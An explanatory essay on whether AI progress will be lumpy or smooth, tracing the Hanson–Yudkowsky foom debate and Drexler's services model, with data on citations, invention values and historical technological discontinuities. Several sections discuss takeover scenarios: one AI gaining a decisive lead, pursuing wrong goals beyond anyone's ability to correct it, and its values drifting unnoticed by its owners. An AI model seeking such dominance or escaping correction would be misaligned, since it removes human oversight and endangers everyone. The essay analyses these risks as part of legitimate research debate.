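# Lumpy or smooth AI progress: Robin Hanson on whether one general agent outcompetes many specialised services

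## What Hanson means by lumpy, and what the dispute is about

In debates about the future of AI, lumpiness is the degree to which something comes in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years as a computer researcher, uses the idea to argue that no single AI system is likely to pull far ahead of the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks one system may well do so. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has proposed that very capable AI could consist of many separate services without a master agent.

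Hanson doubts that there will be a "foom", a fast and local rise in one AI system's ability, driven by self-improvement, that leaves all others behind. Progress is "local" when one team or system has most of it, and "global" when many teams share it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky put the timescale of this rise at weeks or hours and imagined a system that could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades.

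### The exchange from 2008 to 2019

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question between June and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened the main round in November with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

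A few days later, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a product race outdoes the others. One was "lumpy design", meaning that quality varies more between firms when it depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, as does firms' need to buy inputs from each other, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor but thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title. He added another factor, how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into improving that competitor, and said he focused mostly on it.

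Hanson thought his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hand-coded AI is AI that programmers write, as opposed to a working copy of a scanned human brain.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson reported the result in *Debating Yudkowsky* and wrote that it probably meant little, because contrarians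 usually win such debates.

Hanson's report narrows the question to what could put one AI team ahead of the others. Silicon hardware and code that can rewrite itself are great advantages over biological brains, but they give no team a lead because every team has them. An insight into the general architecture of thinking might, if only one team had it. For Hanson, the key issue was therefore how large and powerful the undiscovered insights of that kind are.

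Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the board game Go without studying human games, as evidence for his view. Hanson replied in 2018 that one large advance should not much change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one great earthquake should not much change estimates of earthquakes in general, though two in a row would count for more. He also now said outright that lumpiness was the main reason he could find for expecting local progress. If AI advances are unusually large, he argued, the team that finds one might jump well ahead.

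Drexler's book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), described a world in which AI services supply agents as one product among many, and no such agent is needed to drive progress. Hanson responded on 14 February 2019 in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, where the two senses of "lumpy" diverge.

### Two kinds of lumpiness

Hanson described Drexler's argument as similar to his own but about a different thing. Hanson's earlier writing was about innovation lumpiness, which is how far total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave the example of railway locomotives, which had low innovation lumpiness. The speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive did not improve perfectly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, but the biggest jumps account for only a small fraction of the change.

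Drexler's argument concerns task lumpiness, which is the degree to which one system does a wide range of tasks more efficiently than many separate systems could. Smartphones show high task lumpiness. Most people would rather carry one device than a separate camera, map, music player and alarm clock, partly because all of these need the same screen and battery. Building a house has low task lumpiness, since different trades do the plumbing and the roof, and few customers look for one person who does everything.

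The critics of Drexler whom Hanson discusses in *How Lumpy AI Services?* mostly focus on this second kind. By his account, they accept that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than the insides of those services. But they suspect that efficiency will create large natural "lumps" of service, so broad that breaking them up would be very wasteful, and so capable that they would be frightening if they had the wrong values. Hanson likened this suspicion to the old expectation that capitalism would end in a few giant firms.

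Neither kind of lumpiness implies the other, so there are four combinations. Both are matters of degree, and the table gives only the corners.

| | One wide system does the work best | Many narrow systems do the work best |
|---|---|---|
| **A few large innovations** | One general agent may leave every rival behind. This is the world of foom. | One supplier may leap ahead in a particular service, while others still supply most of the rest. |
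| **Many small innovations** | Several general agents of similar ability compete. | Many suppliers sell specialised services, and none is far ahead. |

Yudkowsky's fears belong in the top left corner and Hanson's expectations in the bottom right. In the bottom left, Hanson is right about innovation but Drexler is wrong about tasks, and the result is a handful of rival general agents, each able to plan and act toward goals across many kinds of work. This outcome is far from both a market of bounded services and one system ruling the world. In the top right, much depends on which service makes the leap. A breakthrough in translation would enrich one company, but a breakthrough in designing new AI systems could carry over into everything else, and its supplier might soon expand beyond that one service.

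### Four meanings of "smooth"

People often describe Hanson as expecting smooth or gradual AI progress, which is partly right. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes him as expecting a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with no single moment at which it happened. But "smooth" can mean that progress is slow, predictable, made up of small steps, or shared among many teams, and Hanson's argument does not need all four.

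Hanson expects rapid change across the world once AI can replace nearly all human workers. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to one of his later posts, quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition of roughly a decade at some time in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. It now doubles in about fifteen years, which means growth of just under 5% a year. An economy that doubled every three months would be sixteen times larger after a year. Hanson's decade is still much longer than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, but both foresee an upheaval faster than anything in recorded history.

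Hanson also estimated, in his September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, that human-level AI was at least a century away. Even if that forecast about timing is badly wrong, his account of who leads once the change begins could still be right.

Predictability does follow, at least in part, from low innovation lumpiness. In the same interview, Hanson first considered the extreme case in which AI arrives all at once, at a random moment, after an average wait of two centuries. The chance of arrival is then one in 200 every year, including next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. With less lumpy progress, the arrival date varies less around its average, and he spoke loosely of a journey that takes 10% more or 10% less time than expected. A simple model gives the same figures. If the journey consists of *n* independent steps, each with a constant chance per year of completion and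 an average duration of *T*/*n* years, the total averages *T* years with a standard deviation of *T*/√*n*. For *T* = 200, the standard deviation is 200 years with a single step and 20 years, a tenth of the total, with a hundred steps. However, small steps make the date predictable only to someone who knows roughly how many remain, and for that Hanson relied on the judgement of experienced AI researchers.

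Yudkowsky's objection, as the Astral Codex Ten essay presents it, is that progress can look gradual in hindsight, on the right graph, without looking gradual by the measures people care about at the time. In the essay's example, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of improvement has stayed the same. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took over much of the gradualist case from Hanson, predicts that world output will complete a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. That prediction could come true whether one company produces most of the new output or thousands of companies share it.

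Hanson and Yudkowsky's real disagreement is over the last meaning, progress that many teams share, which was the subject of their 2011 motion. The size of each advance affects how widely progress is shared but doesn't determine it. A large advance helps every team if its discoverers publish it or rivals quickly copy it, and a long series of small advances can give one team a commanding lead if it keeps them secret. To argue from small advances to many teams of similar ability, Hanson also needs a claim about how quickly advances spread between rivals.

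### Why the answer matters

If one system comes to dominate, its values decide almost everything. Yudkowsky insisted in 2008 that a mind stronger than any other could still be harmless if its final goals were good. But people would have to get those goals right beforehand, because nobody would be strong enough to correct the system later. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with anything like present methods is human extinction.

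If many rivals have similar ability, no one system's values settle the outcome, which depends mostly on the familiar forces of competition, law and politics. Hanson finds this fairly reassuring, since societies already keep tolerable control over firms and other organisations that are more capable than any individual. But in 2018 he also pointed out a drawback. If there were only one main system, a method for stopping an AI's values from drifting would solve the problem for the whole world. With many systems, strong global governance would have to impose the method on all of them, which Hanson thought would be hard to achieve anytime soon. The Astral Codex Ten essay similarly suggests that the more gradual and competitive the change is, the less depends on perfecting the technical details in advance and the more depends on being able to steer governments and companies as it unfolds.

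People still debate this question. Smith reported in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event and on whether to slow AI development to prevent it. Two months earlier, he had published a sceptical guest essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

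### The argument as premises

Hanson's case runs through posts, debates and interviews over some fifteen years, and he borrows part of it from Drexler. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. Large ones are rare, and they usually need many small ones to make them work.
2. AI research follows the same pattern. Broad ability comes mainly from a great stock of knowledge and computing power, and no single insight into thinking in general is likely to be worth more than all the rest.
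3. Rivals can copy, buy or rediscover a leader's advance before the leader turns it into a commanding position.
4. Self-improvement does not overturn premises 1 to 3. The rest of the world also uses better tools to make better tools, and a small project has no evident way of doing so faster than everyone else combined.
5. Many bounded services can together supply general ability, including the ability to build new services.
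6. Separate suppliers usually do a large job more cheaply than one integrated system, except where the parts need close coordination or where good contracts are hard to write.
7. Powerful general technologies spread. Large parts of the world took up farming and industry, and second movers still gained a great deal.

Hanson concludes from premises 1 to 4 that no AI team or system is likely to get far ahead of the others. He concludes separately, from premises 5 and 6, that AI will mostly consist of many specialised services. Premise 7 is historical evidence for the first conclusion and is also relevant to how widely the gains would spread.

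The two conclusions can fail separately. If premise 6 is false, general agents win the market, but there may still be several of them. If premise 1 is false, the damage to the argument is greater, though even a very large advance gives no lasting lead if premise 3 holds. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson made the related argument that the feared scenario needs an advance that is very lumpy, improves abilities broadly, and is kept secret by one project for a long time. He argued that each of these is rare and that all of them together are rarer still. He put the whole scenario at much less than one percent, since it also assumes that the AI turns into an agent, that its values change radically as it grows, and that its owners fail to notice.

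He also told AI Impacts what would change his mind. He would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, and evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would particularly influence him.

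## How large single innovations usually are

Hanson's first premise is that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. He generalises this from other fields, and assumes it holds for AI unless somebody shows that AI is different.

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson argued that most tools, whether skills learned at school or techniques that give a firm an edge, have specific uses, and that these specific tools together supply most of the value. An innovation typically improves one tool by some percentage. If a tool contributes 1% of total output, making it 20% better adds only 0.2% to the total. A very large advance has to improve something that nearly everything else depends on, and there are few such things. Hanson thinks people who expect such an advance in AI picture intelligence as fundamentally simple, so that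 only a few pieces remain to be found and each of them must be big.

Hanson drew his evidence from the literature on innovation, the fairly smooth improvement of locomotives, and citations to scientific papers, which he considered one of the most concrete measures of lumpiness available. The locomotives are the weakest evidence. Hanson recalled the series from memory and gave no figures, and a smooth record for the best machine of each year does not show how much of the improvement came from a few ideas that engineers took decades to perfect. He grants that this happens, because a big insight depends on small advances that spread its effect over time.

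### Citations to scientific papers

Researchers who build on an idea usually cite the paper that reported it, so citations give a rough measure of how much an advance mattered. Hanson claims that citations are spread over papers in much the same way in every field. The evidence comes from Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano's *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), which covered 14 disciplines. Mathematics papers from 1999 averaged about 6 citations and developmental biology papers about 39. But when the researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, the distributions for all the disciplines nearly coincided.

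One lognormal distribution fitted them well. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. The variance of the logarithm, σ², came out at 1.3, and this single number determines how unequal the citations are. Take the top fraction *p* of papers, and let *z* be the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability *p*. Weighting every paper by its citations moves the bell curve of logarithms up by σ standard deviations and leaves its width unchanged. The share of all citations that goes to the top fraction is therefore

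share = Φ(σ − *z*),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With σ = √1.3 ≈ 1.14:

- the top 1% of papers (*z* ≈ 2.33) receive Φ(−1.19), or about 12% of citations;
- the top 10% (*z* ≈ 1.28) receive Φ(−0.14), or about 44%.

Direct counts agree with the curve. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (2016) cites an earlier study by Albarrán and colleagues in which the top 9–10% of articles received about 44% of citations. The fitted variance varied somewhat between disciplines, from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anaesthesiology, which implies that the top tenth of articles received between 39% and 52% of citations.

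Hanson told AI Impacts that this is "not that lumpy". Whether he is right depends on what one compares. On the same curve, about 72% of papers receive fewer citations than average, and together they receive only 28% of all citations. The top 13% of papers receive half. If citations measure value, most of the value does not lie in the small advances, and Hanson's claim, taken literally, is wrong.

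The citation data still support a weaker claim, closer to what Hanson needs, that even the most cited paper gets a small share of its discipline's citations. In the 1999 sample, the top mathematics paper had 191 citations, about 0.4% of the total for the discipline's 8,440 papers. The top astronomy paper had about 0.6%. Even in cybernetics, the discipline nearest to computer science and a small one with 704 papers, the top paper had only 1.7%. A discovery has to be large compared with everything else found at about the same time to put one team far ahead. A top tenth that contains hundreds of papers by hundreds of groups gives nobody such a lead. *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on Hanson's use of the word, complains that he never makes clear how uneven a distribution must be to qualify. For the dispute about foom, the share of the largest single advance is a better measure than the share of the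 top tenth.

The resemblance between fields is also looser than Hanson suggests. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the analysis with about 750,000 papers in 184 fields and, unlike Radicchi and colleagues, included uncited papers. If every field had the same distribution, about 10% of each field's papers would belong to the overall top tenth. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. It fell outside the range of 9% to 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Much of the difference came from the uncited papers. Without them, 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with 14 expected by chance. Waltman and colleagues thought such differences might be real, since a few highly influential papers may dominate some fields while influence is more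 evenly spread in others.

### What inventions earn

The money value of inventions and companies is much more concentrated than citations are. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) compiled eight datasets on profits, royalties and share values in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*. The table gives their estimates of how much the top tenth of each sample captured, with the citation curve for comparison.

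| What is measured | Sample | Share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Citations (lognormal curve) | 14 disciplines | 44% |
| Profits on new drugs, early 1980s | 66 drugs | 48% |
| Profits on new drugs, 1970s | 98 drugs | 55% |
| Gains on venture-capital investments | 670 and 383 investments | 59% and 62% |
| Value of high-technology companies after listing | 110 companies | 62% |
| Value of US inventions patented in Germany | 222 patents | 81–85% |
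| Royalties on Harvard patents | 118 licensed bundles | 84% |
| Value of German patents | 772 patents | 88% |
| Royalties at six US universities | 350–466 licensed bundles a year | 91.5–93% |

The German sample excluded obvious failures, because it covered only inventions whose owners applied for a patent in 1977 and paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep it for its full term, until 1995. Even so, the top 10% of these inventions accounted for 88% of the value. Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal curve was the best fit for most of their samples. On such a curve, a top-10% share of 88% implies that the top 1% holds about 55%. For citations, the top 1% holds 12%.

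The very largest inventions also matter far more here than the very largest papers do. Scherer and colleagues described the upper tail of each sample with the formula *N* = *kV*^(−*a*), where *N* is the number of innovations worth at least *V*. The smaller *a* is, the more slowly *N* falls as *V* rises. If *a* is below 1, the average never stabilises as the sample grows, because an innovation large enough to shift it eventually appears. The estimate of *a* for the most valuable German patents was 0.87, and only the two drug samples had an *a* above 1. If patent values followed the formula exactly with *a* = 0.87, their total would on average be about eight times the largest single value, however many patents were added. The real data deviate from the formula, so this overstates how much the largest patents dominate. Still, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded in *Technology Policy for a World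 of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that even a funder with a very large number of projects cannot average the risk away.

Other methods give lower figures. Some economists infer the value of patents from how long their owners pay to renew them. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* summarises one such study, in which the top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany. But a renewal shows only that a patent was worth more than the fee, so economists using this method have to guess at the value of the most valuable patents.

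The claim that "most of the value is in many small innovations" is therefore wrong about what inventions earn. Hanson has three replies. First, a single patent is a very narrow unit. Scherer and colleagues observed that value was most concentrated among patents, which cover the narrowest subject matter, and least concentrated among drugs, perhaps because several patents often protect one drug. An AI system combines many techniques, so in this respect it resembles a drug more than a patent. Second, profit differs from progress, since a patent can be lucrative because it keeps competitors out. Third, whether an innovation is small depends on what it is compared with. One German patent in the sample was worth about a billion marks, which is enormous for a patent but tiny compared with the German economy.

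The company returns are harder for Hanson to explain away, because a company usually combines many innovations. Scherer and colleagues calculated that $1,000 invested in each of the 110 companies when it was first listed, between 1983 and 1986, would have grown from a total of $110,000 to $534,580 by the end of 1995. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of the final value.

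Those gains accumulated over many months rather than in single leaps. Share values moved roughly as a random walk, in which a company's value is multiplied each month by a random factor, usually close to 1. Over time, this produces a lognormal distribution that becomes more unequal every year, although no single month matters much. This supports Hanson's claim that progress comes in small pieces but weakens the conclusion he draws from it, because small gains that compound can leave a few firms far ahead of the rest without any large innovation.

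Chance during development explains little of the inequality. Scherer and colleagues also simulated 156 firms that had the same potential profit and differed only in their odds of success. The odds were averages from earlier research on industrial laboratories: 57% that a project met its technical goals, 65% that the firm then brought the product to market, and 74% that it then made an adequate return. The top tenth of these firms earned only 24% of the profits. More elaborate simulations suggested that the opportunities were very unequal to begin with.

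### Hanson's citation test

In March 2018 Hanson proposed a way to check whether AI is an exception. If advances in machine learning are much lumpier than advances elsewhere, citations to machine-learning papers should be more unequal too. There would be enough data to check this even if lumpiness had increased only in machine learning, and only in the previous five years. Hanson did not expect recent machine learning to be much lumpier than most fields have been through history.

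Within days Hanson added that his opponents could reply that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the three best results in one field are worth 10, 9 and 8, and in another 1,000, 9 and 8. If researchers in both fields give most of their citations to the best result, fewer to the second and fewer still to the third, both fields will show the same citation pattern, even though the second has just had a revolution. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields. He also suggested that the value of patents might be a more direct measure, and asked whether it was more unequal in computing than elsewhere.

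The objection is stronger than Hanson allowed. In every discipline, papers that already have many citations are more likely to attract new ones, so citing habits could produce the same distribution of citations across fields, whatever the sizes of the advances. Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that people think of mathematics as resting on a few very powerful results, yet its citations follow the same distribution as those of other fields. He concluded that mathematics is no lumpier than other fields by this measure, but the measure could equally be failing to detect lumpiness that exists.

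Some readers of Hanson's proposal objected that companies keep their most important advances secret. He answered that the people who called recent progress lumpy were themselves citing published results, so it was fair to test their claim against such results.

The available evidence leans against Hanson's expectation, though the question remains open. Citations in computer science looked unusually unequal well before the machine learning boom. Franceschet (2009), in *The skewness of computer science*, followed papers from 1999 for about ten years. Among 9,140 journal articles, the top 7% received more than half of the citations. Among 9,013 conference papers, the top 3% received more than half, and a single paper had 2,707 citations, or 7% of the total. That is many times the share of the top paper in mathematics or astronomy.

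Franceschet also reported Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when every paper has the same number of citations, towards 1, when one paper has them all. They were 0.73 for the journal articles and 0.88 for the conference papers. Excluding uncited papers, which made up 21% of the articles and 56% of the conference papers, lowers the coefficients to about 0.66 and 0.73, still above the 0.58 of the lognormal curve. Part of the gap arises because Franceschet pooled all of computer science, including subfields with high and low average citations, whereas Radicchi and colleagues compared each paper only with others in its own discipline.

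*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a result for the period Hanson asked about. It analyses 7.2 million computer science papers and measures how unequally each calendar year's citations were spread among papers cited at least once. The Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality used, was flat until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The coefficient then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. If citations were distributed lognormally, that rise would increase the share going to the top 1% of papers from about 13% to about 19%.

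That is a substantial change in the direction Hanson's opponents would predict. It falls short of the test he proposed, because Lu and colleagues did not compare computer science with other fields over the same years or report machine learning separately. The movement of researchers into AI could also explain the change. More than half of the researchers who changed subfield moved into AI, and AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. When many researchers enter one area, its best-known papers collect more citations, even if they are no bigger advances than the best-known papers of a less crowded period. Lu and colleagues interpret the change as a narrowing of attention.

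Smaller studies add little certainty. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that a few top papers dominate machine learning and computer vision more than other parts of AI. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, the top 1% of papers have 27% of the citations, but the sample mixes old papers with new ones that have had little time to be cited. By contrast, *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) reports that the gap between the most cited papers and the rest at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, was exceptionally large between 2014 and 2017 but shrank after 2020.

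### Jumps in the history of technology

Citations and profits give some indication of the size of contributions, but they don't measure how abruptly a technology improves. To study abruptness, AI Impacts collected historical records of performance, such as the height of the tallest building or the fastest crossing of the Atlantic. It looked for discontinuities, which are sudden advances measured by how many years of earlier progress they equal.

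AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) explains its method with an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

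Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarised the results for 37 trends (the project's main page counts 38). Ten events produced robust jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures;
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships;
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of short messages;
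- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing the ocean;
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of bridge spans;
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in altitude;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic;
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power for a given weight;
- the ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, in the temperature at which superconductivity is possible.

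Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Five were robust and equal to 10 to 100 years of progress, while the other 48 departed from trends too unclear to be sure of the jump.

The George Washington Bridge is the simplest case. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), the longest suspension span grew from 176 to 564 metres between 1826 and 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

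Nuclear weapons were a much larger jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times its power, a jump that AI Impacts estimates was equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of a given amount of explosive power, although its estimates were very uncertain.

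The choice of measure mattered just as much for the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858. For a 140-character message, the cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend, since the fastest ships took over a week. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month.

The size of a jump sometimes depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one expects ship size to grow linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

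On average, large robust jumps contributed 14% of the total progress in a trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one such jump. AI Impacts had earlier written, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, that jumps of more than about ten years' progress seemed to be rare. After the longer investigation, Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

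The selection of cases limits what one can infer from these numbers. The researchers looked for jumps and asked the public to suggest some, so they studied trends that seemed likely to have them. They found at least one large robust jump in 32% of the trends, which they regard as a loose upper bound for technologies in general. To avoid this problem, Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) used 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no interest in discontinuities. He judged that 19 of them had a discontinuity, that 13 might have, and that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one. Assuming that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, he arrived at 4 in 50, which he rounded to about 10%. He made these judgements quickly, mostly from Wikipedia articles, so the figure is only a rough guide. It suggests that a large jump at some point in a technology's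 life is unusual but not extremely rare.

AI Impacts separated features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from measures closer to what people wanted. The features had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, and all the other measures together had 0.7. Someone willing to pay for an extreme feature can often produce one. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record known to the researchers was about 1 mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Both depended on spending as much as on knowledge. Many companies are competing to improve broad ability in AI, so on this evidence a sudden jump is less likely there than in a feature that few people had tried to improve.

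A jump can also mark the start of a faster trend. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. YBa₂Cu₃O₇ was 140 years ahead of that trend in 1987, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If AI behaves the same way, the faster progress after a jump may matter more than the jump itself.

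### Small steps with sudden results

Hanson infers gradual improvement from small innovations, but that inference fails if a technology has a threshold. *Lumpiness* distinguishes two ways in which many small insights might add up. Each could make an AI system slightly better, or most could make almost no difference until one supplies a missing component and the system suddenly becomes far more capable. In the second case, progress is discontinuous even though no single insight was large.

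A reader of Hanson's 2018 proposal gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many improvements preceded it, and none of them alone increased the size of the largest possible nuclear explosion. Together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, one initial split leads to about ten in total before the chain dies out. At 0.99, it leads to about a hundred. Above 1, the chain grows until the material blows itself apart, and at 2, there are more than a trillion trillion splits after 80 rounds. Engineers can approach that threshold of 1 by steadily improving the purity, quantity and arrangement of the material, but the explosive power does not rise steadily with these improvements.

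Grace lists this threshold as one of several features that may explain the jump. Nuclear weapons also used a newly discovered source of energy. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time people understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The case therefore does not show that the threshold alone was enough to produce the whole jump.

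Transatlantic flight is a cleaner example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing needs a range of some 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster and flew farther for the next sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. The first non-stop flight, by Alcock and Brown in 1919, added all those gains in speed to the record at once. They crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

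A jump of this kind was nearly unavoidable with ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its initial speed. It has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, and the fastest aircraft until then in AI Impacts' data on the crossing had managed 288 knots. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

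Thresholds also make it unclear what the size of an innovation means. Suppose that a bomb works only once twenty separate advances have been made. If the size of an advance is the value it added at the time, the last one was worth the whole bomb and the other nineteen were worth nothing. If its size is the value that would be lost without it, each was worth the whole bomb. If the credit is divided equally, each was worth a twentieth. Hanson answered a similar objection, about AI that improves itself, by saying that advances which allow more self-improvement simply are larger lumps. He was judging an advance by its effects, and by that standard the final step across a threshold is a very large innovation, however little work or insight it took. But this also weakens his evidence, because the usual size of innovations in mathematics, medicine or bridge-building cannot show whether AI has a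 threshold of this kind. Hanson counts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as cases in which particular innovations had great value, and he thinks that our ancestors began advancing rapidly after modest improvements carried them past a threshold.

Hanson can still dispute that one team would leave the others behind. A threshold makes the result sudden for every team, but the leader is ahead only until the next team reaches it. In 1919 several crews were preparing to compete for a large prize from the *Daily Mail* for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Alcock and Brown won, but this gave them no lasting control over aviation. If the nearest rival is a month behind, the leader alone has the new ability for that month, which may be harmless if it is an aeroplane but decisive if it is a weapon.

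Some thresholds can be seen in advance. In the early 1950s, anyone who plotted rocket speeds separately from aircraft speeds could have seen that rockets were improving faster and that the record for crossing the ocean would jump once rockets were fast enough to do it. They could not have seen this from the record for crossings alone. Similarly, a chart of the most powerful explosives before the first nuclear test would not have helped anyone predict the jump that followed, and the people who expected it were those who understood chain reactions.

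## How smooth AI progress has been

### AlphaGo Zero and the second lump

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The program began by playing Go at random. A neural network estimated which moves in each position were promising and who would win. A search procedure used those estimates to look ahead and find better moves than the network had suggested. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner, which gave the next round of searching better estimates to start from. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

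Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result, whereas Hanson's argument, as Yudkowsky understood it, treated such accumulated knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains. The program had also improved very quickly without redesigning itself, and Yudkowsky wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement" to get things that look like foom.

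Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge, and a Go program is a narrow tool. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts he readily called AlphaGo a lump, but one in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. DeepMind's ratings also make AlphaGo Zero look less exceptional. In its *Nature* paper, DeepMind rated four successive versions, ending with AlphaGo Zero, at 3,144, 3,739, 4,858 and 5,185 points. The biggest gain came with the third version, which had still learned from human games.

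A simple model puts numbers on Hanson's other reply, that two large advances in a row would count for more than one. Suppose one person expects a large AI advance every 20 years on average, another expects one every 4 years, and the advances arrive at random. If *k* of them arrive in *t* years, the odds shift towards the second person by a factor of

(λ₂/λ₁)^*k* × e^(−(λ₂ − λ₁)*t*),

where λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.25 are the expected numbers per year. One large advance in five years gives a factor of 1.8, which is weak evidence. Two give 9, and three give 46. These rates are invented, but with any similar pair the verdict depends heavily on whether AlphaGo Zero had company. The obvious candidates are the Transformer, large-scale pretraining and reasoning models.

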